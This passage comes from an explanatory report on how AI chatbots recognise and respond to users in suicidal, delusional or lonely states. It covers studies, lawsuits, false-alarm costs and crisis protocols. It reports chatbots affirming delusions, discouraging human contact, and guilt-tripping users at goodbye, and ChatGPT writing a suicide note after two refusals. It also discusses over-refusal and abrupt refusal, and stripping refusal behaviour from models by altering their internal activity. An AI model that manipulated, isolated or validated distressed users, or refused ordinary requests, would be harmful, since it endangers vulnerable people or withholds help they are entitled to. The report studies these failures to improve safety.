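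Warmth and recognition of risk were also imperfect signs that a conversation was safe. Grok recognised the user's risk in 85% of conversations, yet 82.5% of its conversations contained at least five harmful instances. The companion apps often listened without judgement but seldom referred users to crisis support. Simulated bereaved elderly users received more replies that glorified death or displaced human contact, which matters for someone like the widower. The highest rate, 33.4 harmful instances per conversation, occurred when an elderly widow planning suicide talked to a Character.AI bot with a "Bully Cheerleader" persona.

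The exact counts deserve some caution. Six experts reviewed the definitions of the harmful behaviours, but the paper reports no check of the model's labels against clinicians' labels. The experts also disputed some definitions, including "substituting professional care", which only four of the six accepted. That behaviour made up a good part of the increase at the planning stage. Even so, the differences between chatbots are too large for these problems to explain easily. But every simulated user was in crisis, so the test measures how companions respond to danger, not how often ordinary companionship leads to it.

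### Distress inside a false belief

A chatbot can detect that a user is suffering and still fail to help because it has accepted the user's false belief. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 4,200 simulated 16-turn conversations, run in matched pairs. In both versions, the user became equally distressed and finally mentioned self-harm, suicide or harming others. In one version, the user also held a delusion, such as that the AI was a god or that they had a spiritual mission.

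When asked to assess the user, the models identified the distress about equally well whether or not the user was delusional, but some then failed to act on it. During the most dangerous turns, OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, pointed the user towards help in 37.2% of its replies when the user was not delusional, but in only 8.3% when the user was. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 intervened more often when the user was delusional.

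Comforting the user earlier in the chat was correlated with fewer interventions in both versions, so it could not explain the difference. Accepting the user's premise turn after turn was correlated with fewer interventions only when the premise was a delusion. A chatbot that has agreed for ten turns that a man has a divine mission may be unlikely to object when he says the mission requires him to suffer. This explanation is still a hypothesis, because the evidence for it is only correlational.

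How fast the distress rose made no detectable difference to the average result. This is a small caution for anyone using trajectory monitors that how steeply a user declines may matter less than what the chatbot has already agreed to.

Asking the models to assess the user's distress before replying did not solve the problem. Asking them to check for delusional beliefs and then write themselves advice on how to respond worked best, but the check was unreliable in the models that most needed it. Llama-3.1-8B wrongly found delusions in 62% of messages from users who were only distressed, while OLMo-3-7B missed 80% of the messages that did contain delusions.

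### Watching the assistant as well as the user

Together, these studies make a strong case for reading the chatbot's replies. A monitor has to infer whether a man is lonely, deluded or in love, but it can see whether the chatbot told him that his friends don't understand him. Developers can also change the replies, and checking them means handling less of what users have confided.

Three things are especially worth watching:

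| In the replies | Usually harmless | More worrying |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | "That sounds painful" | "You're right, they are all against you" |
| Love or sentience | An endearment in a role-play the user has chosen | A sincere claim to be conscious, or to suffer when the user leaves |
| Other people | Helping the user prepare to talk to a friend | Claiming to be better than a friend, or advising against the talk |

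Sometimes most of the escalation comes from the chatbot. NPR's *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* (2026) describes a woman named Small. ChatGPT told her the date and place she would meet her soulmate, and what that person would be wearing. When she went to check the spot and couldn't find the bench ChatGPT had described, it moved the meeting to a beach a mile away. A monitor that read only her messages might have missed this escalation.

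Commercial design can push in the same direction. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites an audit in which five of six major companion apps used emotional manipulation, such as appeals to guilt, when users said goodbye, and these tactics increased engagement. Replies to goodbyes are convenient to monitor because a healthy reply is simple.

Reading the replies is not enough, however. An assistant can give mostly reasonable answers to someone who is in great danger.

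### Sophie Rottenberg

NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) is about Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old health policy analyst who had left her job in Washington and climbed Kilimanjaro in 2024. That autumn she became anxious and slept badly, and she moved in with her parents in Ithaca, New York. Her father is a psychologist who studies depression. Her parents found her a therapist and took her to doctors. She died by suicide in early February 2025.

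Months later, her best friend asked to see her laptop and found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with ChatGPT. Most of it was everyday help with recipes, job applications and names for a puppy. But Rottenberg had also used a prompt shared on Reddit to make ChatGPT act as a therapist called Harry, and had told Harry she was having suicidal thoughts. Her parents, her best friend and her human therapist did not know.

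ChatGPT praised her courage and gave her a six-step plan, which included seeing a professional, making a safety plan and calling 988. It is unclear whether she ever called. She later asked it to write a suicide note, and it refused twice before writing the note the third time.

Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who read the log for NPR, said ChatGPT responded to what Rottenberg asked for and not necessarily to her state of mind. Whiteside would have talked about the suicidal thoughts first, asking what they had been like that day and what had happened just before them. She would also have explored why Rottenberg did not want to tell her therapist. Rottenberg's mother, Laura Reiley, believes her daughter would have confided in someone without the chatbot, and might be alive. Nobody can know this, because people without a chatbot also hide suicidal thoughts.

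The case does not fit the usual signs of harm well. Rottenberg had a close friend, a loving family and a therapist, and she used ChatGPT mainly as an assistant, so she probably would not have met OpenAI's definition of emotional reliance. The secret may have been the only exclusive part of the relationship. A monitor that checked only the replies would have detected encouragement, a safety plan and a crisis line, and might have rated them good until the note.

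Her own messages were much clearer, because she disclosed suicidal thoughts outright. The course of the conversation could also show that the danger persisted while she did not act on the advice. A monitor could have kept on record that she had suicidal thoughts, that her therapist did not know, and that she kept asking for the note. Her third request, after two refusals, should have made ChatGPT more cautious, but it gave in.

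### The lonely user's chat

In an invented example spanning ten weeks, a man writes to a companion bot at one in the morning. He presents almost the opposite problem, because he never mentions death.

| | Benign version | Harmful version |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | He writes, "I just want to be with her again." The bot asks what he misses most about his former girlfriend. | The same |
| Week 2 | He comes back every night with much the same story, and starts to call the bot "love". | The same |
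| Week 3 | He says he would rather talk to the bot than to people. The bot asks what makes it easier. | He says the same. The bot answers that people will let him down and it never will. |
| Week 4 | He practises telling his friend Dan that he is lonely. The bot plays Dan, then asks when they are meeting. | He practises the same conversation. The bot says Dan wouldn't understand, and he drops the idea. |
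| Week 6 | He says he has to be up at seven. The bot says good night. | He says the same. The bot says it will be lonely without him, and he stays until four. |
| Week 8 | He still writes most nights, and still cries about her. He mentions that Dan is teaching him to cook. | He has been late for work three times and no longer answers Dan's messages. |
| Week 10 | He dreams that she came back, and wakes up sad. The bot says that sounds hard. | He takes a song on the radio as a message from her. The bot agrees that she is calling him, and he books a train to her city. |

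A monitor that counted nights, endearments or sad messages would detect little difference between the two versions until quite late. By the end of the harmful version, his former girlfriend may be in danger too, since she has not asked him to come.

The harmful version first differs in the bot's replies. The monitor could detect in week 3 that the bot was disparaging people, five weeks before the man mentioned any trouble at work. In a real case, the man might stop seeing Dan first, with the bot only going along with it, and then his messages would be the earlier evidence.

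His messages are also the only evidence of any harm the chats are doing him. The bot could make every mistake in the right-hand column with a user who laughs at it, goes to bed at eleven and meets Dan on Saturday. Its replies would still need fixing even though that user would not need help.

Some details in the harmful version could be innocent. He might be late because his shift has changed, and Dan might be the one who stopped writing. The benign version could also be worse than it looks if he drinks every night before he opens the app. But a man who mentions a friend, a meal and an alarm set for seven has given some evidence of a life outside the chat, so missing her every night is not in itself a reason for concern.

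## What do false alarms cost, and how do they weigh against missed danger?

The harm from a false alarm depends mostly on the response it triggers. A helpline banner takes a few seconds of a widower's time and may annoy him. A midnight police visit could frighten him and teach him to keep his thoughts to himself. A change of tone or model, a refusal, a stranger reading the chat, and a message to his daughter fall between these extremes.

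### Banners

An unneeded banner mostly irritates users or makes them feel misjudged. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* tells users that they can dismiss the banner, and that it will not appear again for about two hours. This pause helps mourners. If a widower chatted about a death one evening and the filter raised seven false alarms, he would see only one or two banners. But if he became suicidal an hour after a false alarm, no new banner would appear, and Claude's own replies would have to direct him to help.

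Some people interviewed for *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) objected to unneeded advice from chatbots. One man had mentioned that a single drink now made him tired, and the chatbot told him to see a doctor. He felt "infantilized" because he already knew that doctors existed. A disabled woman said that suggestions such as taking a walk outside could add to her distress. Both were reacting to a chatbot's replies, and a banner beside the chat may bother people less.

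### A different model

In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a system that could switch ChatGPT to another model partway through a chat when the subject became sensitive or emotional. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that each switch applied to a single message and that ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked.

Many subscribers were furious. Nield reports in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* that they could not turn the switching off and often could not tell when it happened. One complained of "silent overrides" and argued that adults should be free to choose a model that suits their risk tolerance.

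The complaints came from people annoyed enough to post, so they don't show how common the annoyance was. They also don't show whether the substitute model gave better answers to people in danger. But a system that reacts to emotional subjects, whether or not there is danger, will affect almost every mourner. The chatbot's manner could change from one message to the next while the widower described his wife's last night.

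### Refusals

Tang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on refusals. They surveyed 21 mental health professionals and 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support, then interviewed ten of the professionals and six of the users. They defined a refusal as any reply in which the chatbot declined to engage as the user expected, including a gentle change of subject.

The survey participants rated examples of refusals on a scale from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). Users gave an average of 3.64 and professionals 4.07. With so few people and such widely spread answers, chance could easily explain that gap. Both groups expected the effects to be worse in the short term (3.49) than in the long term (4.07).

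These ratings are close to neutral, which is milder than the interviews suggest. They are also opinions about examples and don't measure harm. Only 13 of the 32 users had been refused while seeking support themselves, and the examples came from news stories and Reddit posts, where people mostly share bad experiences.

The interviews help explain why a refusal can hurt. The disabled woman had begun talking to ChatGPT about personal matters after a parent died in an accident, and she felt shame the first time it refused a subject. She came to prefer blunt refusals because disguised ones made it harder to work out what had gone wrong. Another user said that when ChatGPT would no longer talk to him, he felt as if he were "losing a friend". He later thought it had been right to tell him to seek help, and wished he had listened sooner.

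The professionals were more inclined to accept the harm. One thought that someone already hopeless might conclude that even the AI did not want to help, and another compared giving someone only a crisis number to the AI hanging up. They still generally favoured referring people to human care because they considered a chatbot's improvised crisis support too unpredictable.

Ni and Yang (2025), in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, argue that a sudden refusal can itself be a harm, which they call Abrupt Refusal Secondary Harm. A user confides in a chatbot and comes to feel safe with it, and then a safety rule ends the exchange, often when the user most needs it to continue. Ni and Yang compare this to a therapist dropping a patient without warning, which therapists regard as abandonment, and they expect some users to feel rejected and stop seeking help from anyone.

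The argument is plausible, but Ni and Yang present it as a concept for researchers to test. It rests on attachment theory, studies of therapy and users' accounts, including one social media post. Findings about therapists may not apply to chatbots, and nobody has shown how often a refusal leads to lasting harm. If they are right, a refusal could also do serious harm when the alarm is correct and the person is in danger.

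### Human review and a message to a friend

When a human reviewer checks an alarm, the user loses some privacy and the reviewer has to read distressing messages. These checks can prevent worse mistakes, but they are hard to provide for everyone. At five minutes each, the 6.4 million weekly false alarms estimated earlier for ChatGPT would occupy more than 13,000 full-time reviewers. A company can avoid this by sending reviewers only the strongest alarms, which means missing more people in danger, or by reviewing only users who have asked for the service.

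OpenAI did the latter for adults in May 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets an adult name another adult, such as a friend or relative, whom OpenAI may notify in a crisis. It works as follows:

1. The user chooses a contact, who has a week to accept.
2. If automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT warns the user that OpenAI may notify the contact. It also suggests ways for the user to start the conversation themselves.
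3. A small team of trained reviewers looks at the situation, usually aiming to finish within an hour.
4. If the reviewers agree that the concern may be serious, the contact receives a short message that self-harm came up in a worrying way, with a request to check in. It includes no part of the chat.

A false alarm frightens the contact and may lead to an awkward conversation for the user. Leaving the transcript out of the notification protects the user's privacy, but then a novelist's sister could not see that the worrying sentence belonged to Martin, a character. OpenAI acknowledges that a notification may not always reflect what the user is going through, and gives no error rate.

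Although an hour is quick for a company to complete a review, it is slow for some crises, since people who have attempted suicide often recall deciding to do so less than half an hour beforehand. The feature may also reach few people. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) found that a new user received no prompt to set it up, and that ChatGPT at first failed to recognise the feature when asked about it. OpenAI claimed "good adoption" but gave no number.

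Ursula Whiteside, the psychologist who read Sophie Rottenberg's chats, told NPR that her focus groups of people with experience of suicidal thoughts wanted an option like this that they could set up while thinking clearly. Another psychologist, Jennifer Lockman, doubted that it would reach people who had never told anyone about such thoughts, because those seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden.

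How people receive such an alert depends heavily on whether the user agreed to it. In October 2014, Samaritans launched Samaritans Radar, an app for Twitter. Anyone could sign up, and the app then scanned the tweets of everyone they followed for phrases such as "help me" and "need someone to talk to", and emailed the subscriber when it found one. The people whose tweets it scanned had not agreed to this and did not know who had signed up.

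Samaritans meant the emails for friends, but a stalker or bully could also subscribe and learn when a victim was at their lowest. Some people with mental health problems said they would stop tweeting about how they felt. Samaritans suspended the app after nine days, too soon to tell whether it had helped or harmed anyone, and later closed it permanently. The episode does show how quickly people can lose trust in a well-meant monitor.

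### Police, hospitals and silence

Unwanted emergency help can violate someone's privacy, take away their liberty and make them less willing to speak. One user interviewed by Tang and colleagues avoided 988 because she feared it would lead to a police visit. She said the line had once checked her location. Crisis lines send help without consent in only a small share of contacts, but callers cannot be sure it won't happen to them.

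Some of the best evidence on forced treatment concerns borderline cases. In 2025, Natalia Emanuel, Pim Welle and Valentin Bolotnyy published a study of involuntary hospitalisation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Some doctors there commit patients more readily than others, and chance largely decides which doctor a patient sees, so the researchers could estimate the effect of commitment on patients about whom doctors would disagree. Commitment nearly doubled these patients' chance of dying by suicide or overdose in the following three months.

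The result does not apply to patients whom every doctor would commit, and a welfare check differs from a hospital stay. But chats that a monitor can't clearly classify are likely to produce borderline cases, so emergency action may not always be the safe choice.

Fear of such action also keeps people silent. In a study published in 2020, the psychologists Matt Blanchard and Barry Farber asked 66 therapy clients why they had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapists. Practical consequences outside therapy, above all being sent to hospital against their will, were a reason for 70% of them. Some expected this even for disclosing mild suicidal thoughts. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites research finding that teenagers often fear that telling a professional will lead to a call to their parents.

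A therapist interviewed by Tang and colleagues said that after she has to escalate, clients often feel betrayed and decide to tell her nothing more, in case she calls the police again. She can try to repair the relationship over later sessions, but a chatbot may not get that chance, because the user can open another app or leave out the suicidal thoughts next time. False alarms can therefore make a monitor worse at detecting danger, because the users most at risk learn which words to avoid.

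### Missed danger

The argument for accepting many false alarms is that missing a real danger can lead to a death. The lawsuit over Adam Raine's death alleges that ChatGPT detected the danger but didn't respond adequately. Other people in danger may get no response at all.

Mock and colleagues measured how often chatbots fail teenagers in such situations. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios, which the researchers expanded into 983 versions. The simulated teenager stated the problem openly in some versions, and in others hinted at it, declined help or argued with the chatbot. The researchers ran 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots. In about half of the conversations, they added an instruction that the user was aged 13 to 17 and that safety came first. A language model scored the replies against 22 criteria.

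The added instruction to be careful with teenagers reduced the overall failure rate from 43.3% to 24.9%, and failures on emotional dependence from 54% to 15%. But it did little to help the chatbots notice hints. They still failed to respond properly to indirect signs of suicide risk in 52% of the cases where such signs appeared, and to self-harm in about 75%.

These figures are high partly because a chatbot failed a criterion if it did so in any version of a scenario. The researchers tested the chatbots through developers' interfaces rather than the companies' own apps, where a banner might have caught some of the failures. The model that scored the replies agreed only moderately well with clinicians when a criterion applied (0.66, where 1 is perfect). None of these problems seems large enough to make the results reassuring.

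More alarms would not have fixed all the failures. The researchers checked whether saved reasoning from some of the chatbots mentioned the risk. When it did not, 66% of replies failed. When the reasoning mentioned the risk but did not plan every required step, 58% still failed. The failure rate dropped to 14% only when the reasoning planned every step. Those cases may have been easier, but the comparison suggests that an alarm helps little unless a good response follows.

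Alarms to parents may also be rare. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports on a test by Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns for children's safety online. OpenAI disputed the findings. Two alerts in 450 prompts is not a detection rate, because some of the prompts may not have called for an alert.

Anthropic says it would rather offer support to someone who doesn't need it than miss someone who could use it. That preference is reasonable when the support is a banner the user can dismiss, but it would be much harder to defend if it meant phoning the widower's daughter.

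### How likely must danger be?

A simple calculation shows why the same alarm can justify one response and not another. Let p be the probability that the user is in danger. Let B be the average benefit of acting if they are, and C the average cost of acting if they are safe. Acting produces an expected benefit of p × B and an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, so it is worthwhile when

p × B > (1 − p) × C

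Adding p × C to both sides gives p × (B + C) > C, and therefore

p > C ÷ (B + C)

The right-hand side is the threshold, the lowest probability of danger that justifies the action. The values below are invented for illustration, and one unit is the harm done by showing a banner to somebody who doesn't need it. The last column applies them to an alarm with a 12% chance of being real, like the alarms from Verily's filter in its second test.

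| Action | C | B | Threshold | Justified by a 12% alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show a banner | 1 | 50 | 2% | Yes |
| Switch to a more careful model | 3 | 60 | 5% | Yes |
| Ask a trained person to review the chat | 10 | 150 | 6% | Yes |
| Call a relative | 100 | 300 | 25% | No |
| Send the police | 600 | 400 | 60% | No |

The banner has an expected benefit of 0.12 × 50 = 6 and an expected harm of 0.88 × 1 = 0.88, so it is well worth showing. The call would help a person in danger six times as much as the banner would, but it would do 100 times as much harm to a person who is safe. Its expected harm is therefore 88, which exceeds its expected benefit of 36.

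The threshold for acting depends only on the ratio of B, the good an action does if the person is in danger, to C, the harm it does if they are safe. If an alarm is right 12% of the time, acting on it is justified when B is more than about 7.3 times C (0.88 ÷ 0.12). Someone who thinks that calling the widower's daughter would do him ten times as much good if he is in danger as harm if he is safe should therefore call her. The formula doesn't determine the ratio, so people who disagree about the call need to argue about that.

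Further evidence can move a case over a threshold. Suppose a reviewer correctly confirms 90% of the real alarms and wrongly confirms 10% of the false ones. After the reviewer confirms a 12% alarm, the chance that it is real becomes

(0.12 × 0.90) ÷ (0.12 × 0.90 + 0.88 × 0.10) ≈ 0.55

Under these values, that is enough to justify calling a relative, but not the police. It also explains why OpenAI would have reviewers check an automated alarm before the trusted contact is notified.

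The 12% used for p is the chance that clinicians would call the message a crisis. Most people in a crisis will not attempt suicide, so B must be the average benefit to everyone in that group, not the value of a life saved. B also depends on whether the action works, which researchers have estimated for safety plans but apparently not for banners.

For ordinary ChatGPT messages, the two estimates of the share of Verily's alarms that would be real were 6% and 0.3%. Only the first is above the 2% threshold, so even a banner would fail the test under the second.

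The formula also leaves out the harm done when people hear about an intervention and decide to hide their own thoughts. If each call to a relative causes K of this harm, whether or not the alarm was real, the threshold becomes (C + K) ÷ (B + C). With K at 40, the threshold for the call rises from 25% to 35%. This harm is probably small for a banner and large for a police visit.

The formula also assumes that the action helps a person in danger. If Ni and Yang are right about abrupt refusals, B may be zero or negative for ending the conversation, and then no probability of danger would justify ending it. Withholding the dose of a drug, by contrast, can protect someone in danger while the conversation continues.

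### Do laws and lawsuits reward over-flagging?

American state laws on companion chatbots mostly aim to prevent missed danger. Twelve states had passed such laws by September 2026, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). All twelve require companies to detect users' expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer those users to help. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require further steps when the signs are severe or repeated.

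The basic duty is easy to defend because it addresses a real gap. Lines for Life's *Governor Highlights Oregon Law Requiring AI Companion Apps to Connect Teens* points out that a teenager could previously describe a crisis in detail and get a reply that didn't mention help. Lines for Life has an interest in the law, which sends people to crisis lines like the ones it runs, but its description of the gap is accurate.

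The penalties are lopsided, however. Oregon's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) lets a person injured by a violation sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) has a similar rule. Neither penalizes an unneeded referral. In *Oregon SB 1546*, the law firm Baker Botts says the right to sue moves companies from "monitor and respond" to "prevent or pay".

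Later in 2026, California extended the duty from referring users to alerting parents. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, on 10 September. Companies must alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, and could face legal liability for failing to act (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). OpenAI supported the law. A summary on the California Senate website describes the trigger more narrowly, as a credible threat of imminent self-harm or knowledge that the child has harmed themselves.

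The threshold formula shows how liability could change a company's choice. Suppose the table's values for a call or message to a relative are correct, so the threshold is 25%. The family bears most of the harm from a false alarm, so the company might count only 10 of the 100 units. Avoiding a lawsuit might add 100 to the 300 units of benefit. The company's threshold would then be 10 ÷ (400 + 10), or about 2.4%, and it would contact a parent over an alarm with a 12% chance of being right, even though the family would be better off if it didn't.

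Adults may also receive protections meant for children. Adam's Law requires companies either to determine every user's age or to apply the protections for minors to everyone (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). A company that chose the second option could give a 78-year-old widower a chatbot designed to be safe for a 13-year-old boy.

Companies also have reasons not to over-flag. Users can leave, and their anger over model switching showed OpenAI that they object to interference. Monitoring can lead to lawsuits, as it did in the Lawrence schools. Hanson notes in *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots* that detecting suicidal thoughts means inferring facts about a user's health, which privacy laws in Washington and Connecticut restrict. A company that flags everyone collects more of this information and takes on more legal risk.

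Much also depends on how courts read the laws, and cautious companies are likely to read vague duties broadly. Several of the laws require "evidence-based" detection methods, but Hanson knows of no widely validated method for predicting suicide outside clinical settings. None of the laws sets a specific threshold for ending a chat. New York's law of October 2026 bans features such as flattery and encouragement of secrecy for users under 18, but a policy analyst quoted in ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) says several of its terms are broad or undefined.

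There is no direct evidence yet that companies have lowered their thresholds because of these laws. The incentive to do so seems strongest for referrals, which cost a company almost nothing, and legislators may have wanted this. The effect on the quality of replies is more worrying. Tang and colleagues warn that rules like California's may favour standard replies that are easy to defend in court over replies that suit the person. Oregon's law partly addresses this by requiring companies to use clinical expertise in deciding how a chatbot responds when a user remains suicidal after a referral.

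A bill described by the California Assembly would go further than a referral by introducing a "crisis interruption pause". The chatbot would stop replying to break the user's rumination and encourage contact with a person, and a human moderator would decide what happens next. The bill would require companies to judge the context of a remark and not rely on keywords alone. A pause after a false alarm could still feel to the user much like the refusals that Tang and colleagues studied.

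The public will not be able to tell from official reports how many referrals were mistaken. Oregon and California require companies to report how many referrals they make each year, but a company whose referrals were 72% correct and one whose referrals were 12% correct could publish the same total. The reports would be more useful if they also included how many referrals in a random sample clinicians had judged unnecessary, but California's law limits the report to the referral count and descriptions of the company's protocols.

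## What should an assistant do when it cannot tell?

With the invented values in the last section, a 12% chance of danger justified showing a banner but not phoning a relative. An unclear remark often leaves an assistant in about that position. The assistant can't wait for more information before answering, because the user expects a reply.

### Engaging is not enough

*Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) tested what helps language models respond to people who disclose suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Eight models answered about 3,250 social media posts from three sets, including 1,504 from a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts. They did so under four conditions: with no added guidance, with labels describing the risks in the post, with a response protocol developed with clinicians, and with both the labels and the protocol. For the Reddit posts, the labels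 named themes such as loneliness or feeling like a burden. For the other two sets, the labels indicated only that human annotators had marked the post as self-harm.

GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, judged the replies. It looked for 29 kinds of risk, such as missing signs of suicidal thoughts or giving wrong information about where to get help. It also recorded refusals, which here include replies that only sent the person elsewhere or offered generic sympathy. The table covers five of the models on the Reddit posts. Each cell gives the percentage of replies with at least one risk, then the percentage that were refusals.

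| Model | Post alone | With labels | With protocol | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 49.3 / 21.5 | 59.4 / 18.6 | 5.2 / 10.7 | 3.0 / 0.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.5 / 12.9 | 71.8 / 1.2 | 2.6 / 1.4 | 2.7 / 0.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 39.4 / 3.3 | 56.7 / 1.2 | 3.1 / 0.9 | 2.5 / 0.3 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 51.7 / 0.9 | 64.4 / 0.2 | 3.0 / 0.3 | 2.3 / 0.2 |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 17.8 / 0.4 | 18.6 / 0.6 | 2.2 / 0.3 | 1.9 / 0.3 |

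Labels made the models with the highest refusal rates more willing to engage, but their replies were no safer. On the Reddit posts, risk rose significantly for four of the eight models and fell significantly for none. Some models improved on the other posts, but the share of Gemma's replies to posts from X that contained inaccurate information rose from 13.6% to 63.2%. Inaccuracies across these tests included irrelevant resources and advice to take needlessly drastic steps.

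The prompt's wording may explain part of the rise on Reddit. The prompt told the models not to mention the labels explicitly. A model that took this to mean it should not mention suicide would have lost marks for ignoring the danger.

The researchers also suppressed refusal directly in two of the models by removing a pattern of internal activity associated with refusing harmful requests in general. On a sample of Reddit posts with extra refusals, Llama's refusal rate fell from 34.0% to 0.3%, but the share of its replies with a risk rose from 48.2% to 71.9%. Its replies also mentioned the danger of suicide less often. Phi-4-mini changed in the same direction. Suppressing refusal made the models answer posts they had not learned how to answer.

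The protocol gave them that. It has three levels:

- **Crisis.** The model says that it is concerned, acknowledges the distress, gives emergency and crisis-line numbers, encourages the person to contact someone they trust, and asks whether they are safe now. It keeps the reply under about 150 words and offers no coping exercises or problem-solving.
- **Elevated.** The model responds to what the person shared, asks directly about thoughts of suicide, mentions the crisis line and encourages contact with others. It may suggest one short coping step.
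- **Standard.** The model helps with what the person asked, and does not raise suicide unless the post calls for it.

At every level, the model must never promise confidentiality or claim to have alerted anybody. With the protocol alone, risk fell significantly in 22 of 24 comparisons, and refusals fell among the models that had refused most. When the labels were added, risk fell in all 24 comparisons.

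The size of the improvement is less certain than it looks. The judge was not told which condition had produced a reply, but the protocol includes much of what the checklist scores, such as naming the danger and referring the person to others. A model can therefore score well by following the protocol, whether or not its reply would help anyone. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that a model's judgement cannot establish whether people in distress would find a reply supportive. They also tested single posts, not conversations.

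More importantly for mourners and novelists, the study did not measure false alarms, because nearly all the posts came from people discussing suicide or self-harm. The protocol puts anyone who expresses a wish to die at the crisis level. If a model read the widower's "I just want to be with her again" as a wish to die, it would give him emergency numbers and no help with anything else he had asked, so the elevated level suits him much better.

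### Company rules and test scores

Company rules are similar but more general. Anthropic wants Claude to recommend human support, including trusted friends and family as well as helplines and professionals. In October 2025, OpenAI revised its written principles to state more explicitly that its models should support users' real relationships, avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may be linked to distress, and pay closer attention to indirect signs of suicide risk.

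In late 2025, Anthropic tested how well its models followed its approach:

| Test | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate reply to a single message with clear risk | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Refusal of a single benign request | 0% | 0.075% | 0.075% |
| Appropriate behaviour over several turns | 56% | 78% | 86% |
| Appropriate reply after taking over a troubled conversation | 36% | 73% | 91% |

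Claude refused only 0.075% of the benign requests, but those were on topics such as suicide prevention research. Anthropic put fiction and indirect expressions of distress in a separate, ambiguous group, so this rate is weak evidence about how Claude would treat the novelist. The multi-turn test is more relevant because it checked whether Claude asked clarifying questions and offered resources without being overbearing. Even the best model fell short in about one scenario in seven.

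OpenAI's October 2025 version of GPT-5 complied with its rules in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the August version. These scores can't be compared with Anthropic's because each company wrote its own test.

Newer models have not improved on every measure. Anthropic reported some regressions in how Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 answered users who discussed suicide and self-harm. These were largely corrected by updates to the system prompt, the standing instructions Claude receives in Anthropic's app. Anthropic found that Opus 5 behaved about as well as Opus 4.8 over several turns, but sometimes gave longer and more detailed answers than desirable when the aim was to reduce harm. Anthropic also reported that Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects, but gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests of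 all kinds somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

### After the user says no

In the most recent comparison across companies, an audit by Nepal and colleagues, a simulated user turned down every referral from 17 chatbots. All 2,550 conversations included a referral, and 99.7% had one in the first reply. The chatbots differed in how long they persisted after the user refused. Claude Opus 5.5 kept recommending outside help through an average of 0.01 refusals, the lowest of the 17, and Gemini 3.7 Flash through 9.94 of a possible 10, the highest.

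These are the results for seven of the chatbots in September 2026:

| Chatbot | Still referring after 10 refusals | Asked about safety after a refusal | Advised making the means harder to reach | Referred again after a change of subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.3% | 2.0% | 3.8% | 99.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 89.3% | 5.1% | 6.3% | 96.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0% | 50.3% | 6.4% | 4.7% |
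| GPT-6 Sol | 26.0% | 97.0% | 64.7% | 82.7% |
| ChatGPT's default model | 0% | 98.4% | 66.1% | 34.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 99.4% | 14.0% | 35.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 100% | 28.9% | 76.0% |

The first and last columns are shares of conversations, and the middle two are shares of replies. The middle two need careful reading because the refusals stopped as soon as a chatbot replied without a referral. Opus 5.5's 100% is therefore based on little more than one reply per conversation, while Gemini 3.7 Flash gave about ten.

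Still, both extremes have drawbacks. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept repeating advice that the user had rejected and rarely asked whether the user was safe. Opus 5.5 asked about safety but dropped the referral immediately, though it usually raised it again when the user changed the subject. Neither often asked the obvious question of why the user did not want help. Across all the chatbots, 8,818 replies urged outside help, but only 173 of those (2.0%) asked what was stopping the user from getting it.

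Gatekeeper training, which prepares ordinary people to help someone who is suicidal, puts more weight on that question. Trainees learn to ask about suicide, persuade the person to accept help, and connect the person to it. Part of persuading is finding out what is in the way, because someone who fears a police visit needs different help from someone with no phone credit.

The chatbots responded to how serious the disclosure was, but mostly after the change of subject. They refused 1.26 more times on average when the user had expressed intent than when the user had expressed a passive wish to be dead. They referred the user again in 68.4% of conversations about intent and 40.0% of those about a passive wish.

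In all five pairs of consecutive versions, the newer chatbot gave up sooner. Nepal and colleagues could not determine why, or whether this was bad for users. Their study can't show how persistent a chatbot should be, because nobody knows whether a real person would have accepted help after the second offer, the tenth, or a different question. The simulated user had no life story, and the researchers tested the models without system prompts, although Anthropic's results suggest that system prompts can make a real difference.

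A reasonable compromise is to make the offer once, ask what makes it hard to accept, and adapt to the answer. If the user declines again, the assistant can keep talking and return to the subject when something new comes up or the chat is about to end. The assistant should be much more persistent with someone who has a plan for tonight.

### A bridge to other people

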